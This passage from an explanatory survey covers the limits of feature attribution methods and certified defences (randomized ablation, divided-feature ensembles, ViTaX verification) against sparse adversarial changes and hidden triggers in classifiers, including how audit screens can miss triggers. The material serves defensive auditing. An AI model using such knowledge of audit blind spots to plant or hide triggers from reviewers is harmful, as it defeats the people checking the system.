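An example with one feature shows why. Suppose the feature is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in the baseline, and its value in the input is 0.5. With only one feature, completeness requires the attribution to equal the output at 0.5 minus the average output. If the model simply returns the feature, both are 0.5, so the attribution is 0 even though the output rises everywhere. If the output instead rises from 0 to 1 as the feature goes from 0 to 0.4, and then stays at 1, the average is 0.8, so the attribution is 0.2 even though the output is flat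 around 0.5. The proof generalises this by keeping the model's behaviour near the input fixed and adjusting the output further away until the attribution has the desired value.

The theorem covers integrated gradients and SHAP's interventional Shapley values. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for observational Shapley values but have not proved one. The theorem doesn't cover plain gradients, which are linear in this sense but not complete. Plain gradients correctly identify whether the output is sensitive to a sufficiently small change. All these methods give the right answer for linear models, so the theorem needs its fourth premise.

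The theorem concerns the worst model of a given type, and training may rarely produce such models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and moved features by up to 10% of their range. They tested whether attribution methods could predict if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Gradients and two related methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method beat guessing by much on images. The image tests treated each pixel as a feature, so attributions for larger regions might do better.

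### Whether the theorems reach mutual information

The main theorem doesn't cover information scores because they are not complete. The Shapley shares of the information about the output add up to the output's entropy over the whole dataset, rather than to the difference between one output and an average. The scores aren't linear either, since a feature's information about a sum depends on how much the other terms vary.

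Mutual information scores cannot guarantee robustness, because two classifiers can have nearly identical scores and still differ in how easily they are attacked. Suppose two classifiers with two classes disagree on one input in a million. Their output entropies, with or without some features known, can differ by at most the binary entropy h(0.000001), or about 0.00002 bits. Any feature's mutual information with the output, conditional or not, therefore differs by less than 0.00005 bits between the two classifiers. But an attacker may use exactly those inputs on which they disagree. One classifier may be stable around a particular app while the other reverses its decision when a single string changes, and no realistic sample would distinguish their scores.

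Attributions can also be manipulated through small changes to an input or a model that leave the predictions almost the same. This has led researchers to look for attribution methods with more stable results, but stable attributions do not imply a robust classifier. A linear classifier has the same gradient for every input, so its gradient attribution is perfectly stable, even for inputs so close to the boundary that a tiny change reverses the decision. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) argues that common tests confuse the stability of the attribution method with the robustness of the classifier. In one of its examples, adding random noise of up to 0.05 per pixel to copies of an image made a network misclassify about half of them. If the attributions of those copies differ, the cause may be the network rather than the attribution method.

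Bilodeau and colleagues recommend querying the model directly. If its output can't change faster than a known rate, an auditor who tries enough random values in the range will probably find any substantial response. For ten pixels that may each vary by 5%, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations detect a 1% change in the output more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. Five evaluations are enough for one pixel, but the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features that can change together.

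### Certificates from hiding most of the input

A robustness certificate covers every change within a stated limit, including untested ones. In *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, Levine and Feizi (2019) obtain certificates against sparse changes by building a classifier that processes only a small part of its input at a time.

1. Train a base classifier on images in which all but k randomly chosen pixels are hidden.

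2. To classify a new image, hide all but k random pixels, record the base classifier's answer, repeat this thousands of times and return the most common answer.

3. Suppose an attacker changes ρ of the d pixels. A random choice of k pixels misses all of the changed ones with probability C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. In those cases the base classifier receives exactly what it would have received before the attack. The share of votes for any class can therefore change by at most

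   Δ = 1 − C(d − ρ, k) / C(d, k)

4. If the winning class has more than ½ + Δ of the votes, it still has a majority after any such attack.

Images of handwritten digits have d = 784 pixels, of which Levine and Feizi keep 45. Eight changed pixels give Δ = 0.378, so the winning class needs about 88% of the votes. With twelve changed pixels Δ exceeds ½, so no certificate for this classifier can cover more than eleven. The auditor must estimate the vote share from a sample. Levine and Feizi use 10,000 random choices of pixels for each certificate, which then holds with 95% confidence.

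The median certificate in the table is the largest number of changed pixels for which at least half of the test images have a guarantee. Misclassified images count as having no guarantee.

| Images | Accuracy, ordinary network | Accuracy, with hidden pixels | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.1% | 96.7% | 8 of 784 pixels |
| Small photographs | 93.0% | 78.3% | 7 of 1,024 pixels |
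| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 76.2% | 61.0% | 16 of 50,176 pixels |

The loss of accuracy is large for photographs. The certificates are also conservative. On a subset of the digits, a simulated attack had to change a median of 31 pixels to defeat the protected classifier, compared with 9 for an ordinary network. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) adds that a median gives only a small part of the information. On ImageNet, the median certificate rises from 16 pixels to 33 if we leave out the misclassified images.

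### Certificates from dividing the features

In *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2023) divide the features among many small models and return the class with the most votes. No two models share a feature, so changing one feature can change at most one vote. If 15 of 21 models vote for one class and 6 for another, four switched votes leave the result at 11 to 10, so the decision withstands any change to four features. In general, the number of changed features a decision is guaranteed to withstand is half the gap in votes, rounded down, with a small adjustment for ties.

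This guarantee doesn't depend on sampling. It also covers an attacker who alters the same few features throughout the training data, since those features affect only the models that use them, but it doesn't cover changes to the training labels.

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their method with a later, stronger version of randomized ablation. The last two datasets are tabular. For these, the certificate guarantees that a predicted temperature stays within 3°C of the true value, or a predicted house price within 15%, and accuracy means the share of predictions within those margins.

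| Dataset | Certificate, divided features | Accuracy | Certificate, randomized ablation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs | 13 pixels | 62.4% | 10 pixels | 64.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 12 pixels | 87.2% | 10 pixels | 93.1% |
| Weather | 4 features | 76.1% | 1 feature | 75.2% |
| House prices | 3 features | 65.5% | 1 feature | 67.2% |

When Hammoudeh and Lowd chose settings that gave the same median certificate as randomized ablation, their method was more accurate on all four datasets. The figures of 13 and 12 pixels come from a two-round vote, in which models that voted for neither of the two leading classes help to decide between them; a simple vote certified 11 and 9 pixels. Certifying a photograph took about 7 milliseconds, compared with 5.4 seconds for randomized ablation, but training the 115 models took about ten times as long.

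Dividing the features also discards information that they carry only in combination. For example, if each model received one bit, no model could learn anything about parity. However, the method does connect evenness to robustness, which according to Hammoudeh and Lowd is greatest when information is divided equally among the models and all of them perform well. If one model were excellent and the rest were guessing, the voting gap would be narrow and the certificate small.

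The certificate counts features, so an attacker who controls a source shared by ten features may change ten votes. Developers can avoid this by giving all the features from one source to the same model. A shortcut that is present throughout the input is harder to deal with. If all photographs of one class came from the same camera, every model might learn to recognise that camera from its own share of the pixels. The votes would be unanimous and the certificates large, but the ensemble would fail on photographs from another camera, because they differ in far more pixels than any certificate covers.

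### Certificates for an existing network

Both of these methods require a new classifier, but formal verification can prove properties of a network already in use. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) presents ViTaX, a method that tests a prediction against one particular mistake, such as reading a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit.

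1. Rank the pixels by the size of the gradient of the wrong class's score.

2. Take a number of pixels from the top of the ranking and consider all the images that result from changing each of them by up to ε, with the other pixels fixed.

3. Pass this whole set through the network, layer by layer, to find a range that contains every possible score for each class. If the lowest score for the correct class is above the highest score for the wrong one, no image in the set can produce that mistake.

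4. Repeat with more pixels if the proof succeeds and fewer if it fails, halving the search range each time. For 784 pixels this takes about ten proofs.

The proof applies to one image, one set of pixels, one size of change and one wrong class. The classifier could still mistake the stop sign for a "no passing" sign, or for a speed limit sign if other pixels changed. Within those limits, the proof holds even if the gradients ranked the pixels poorly, because the ranking only determines which pixels the method tests.

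Wang and colleagues write that an empty set of pixels arises only when the prediction isn't robust, which is true of an exact solver. The faster solver in their main tests calculates ranges that may be too wide, so it can fail to prove a true claim. On a small network, the exact solver certified an average of 130 pixels in 31 seconds, while an approximate one certified 111 in 2 seconds. A failed proof is therefore a reason to look further, rather than evidence of an attack.

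For now, ViTaX's strict proofs apply to small networks. In the main tests, ViTaX took 12 seconds per handwritten digit and 47 seconds per traffic sign, compared with 700 and 1,536 seconds for VeriX, an earlier method that considers all wrong classes. It took about a minute per image on the largest network, which had 693,802 parameters, whereas even the small language model in Redwood Research's experiment has about 1.7 billion. For the larger networks, Wang and colleagues also switched to CP-Star, a solver that uses conformal prediction to estimate ranges statistically from samples. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) describes this approach in the same software as better suited to large networks but limited to probabilistic guarantees.

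### Attribution as a screen for stronger tests

ViTaX takes 47 seconds to check one traffic sign against one wrong class, so checking 10,000 signs would take about 130 hours. The best argument for attributions is that they help an auditor decide where to spend that time. They take little compute, and they don't have to guarantee anything if a stronger test follows.

ViTaX works this way. Wang and colleagues compared pixel rankings and found that the proof failed after fewer pixels when they ranked by gradient than when they ranked by integrated gradients or at random. An earlier failure means that the ranking put more dangerous pixels at the top, so ranking by gradient did direct the solver to the places where the network was weakest. A stress test can also serve as a screen. Cenacchi and colleagues, whose "certificates" are audit records and not proofs, found 88.9% of the brittle confident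 predictions by reviewing the 20% with the highest fragility scores.

If a feature has a high score but the classifier doesn't use it, the auditor wastes one test. The opposite error is much more serious, because if a feature has a low score but can reverse decisions, the auditor never tests it. Scores are therefore useful for choosing which features to test but unreliable for ruling features out. Grouping features by source before scoring them removes one cause of misleadingly low scores, and adding each candidate feature to a few inputs catches simple triggers.

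The auditor can also estimate how much the screen misses by directly testing a random sample of the low-scoring features. If none of 300 sampled features reverses a decision, then with 95% confidence fewer than 1% of all low-scoring features would do so in the same test. Among a million low-scoring strings, that still allows nearly 10,000 undetected triggers, which may be too many when an attacker needs only one.

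A screen isn't worth using when the table has fifty columns and the classifier is fast, because the auditor can alter every column, and every pair of columns, on thousands of inputs and see directly which decisions change.
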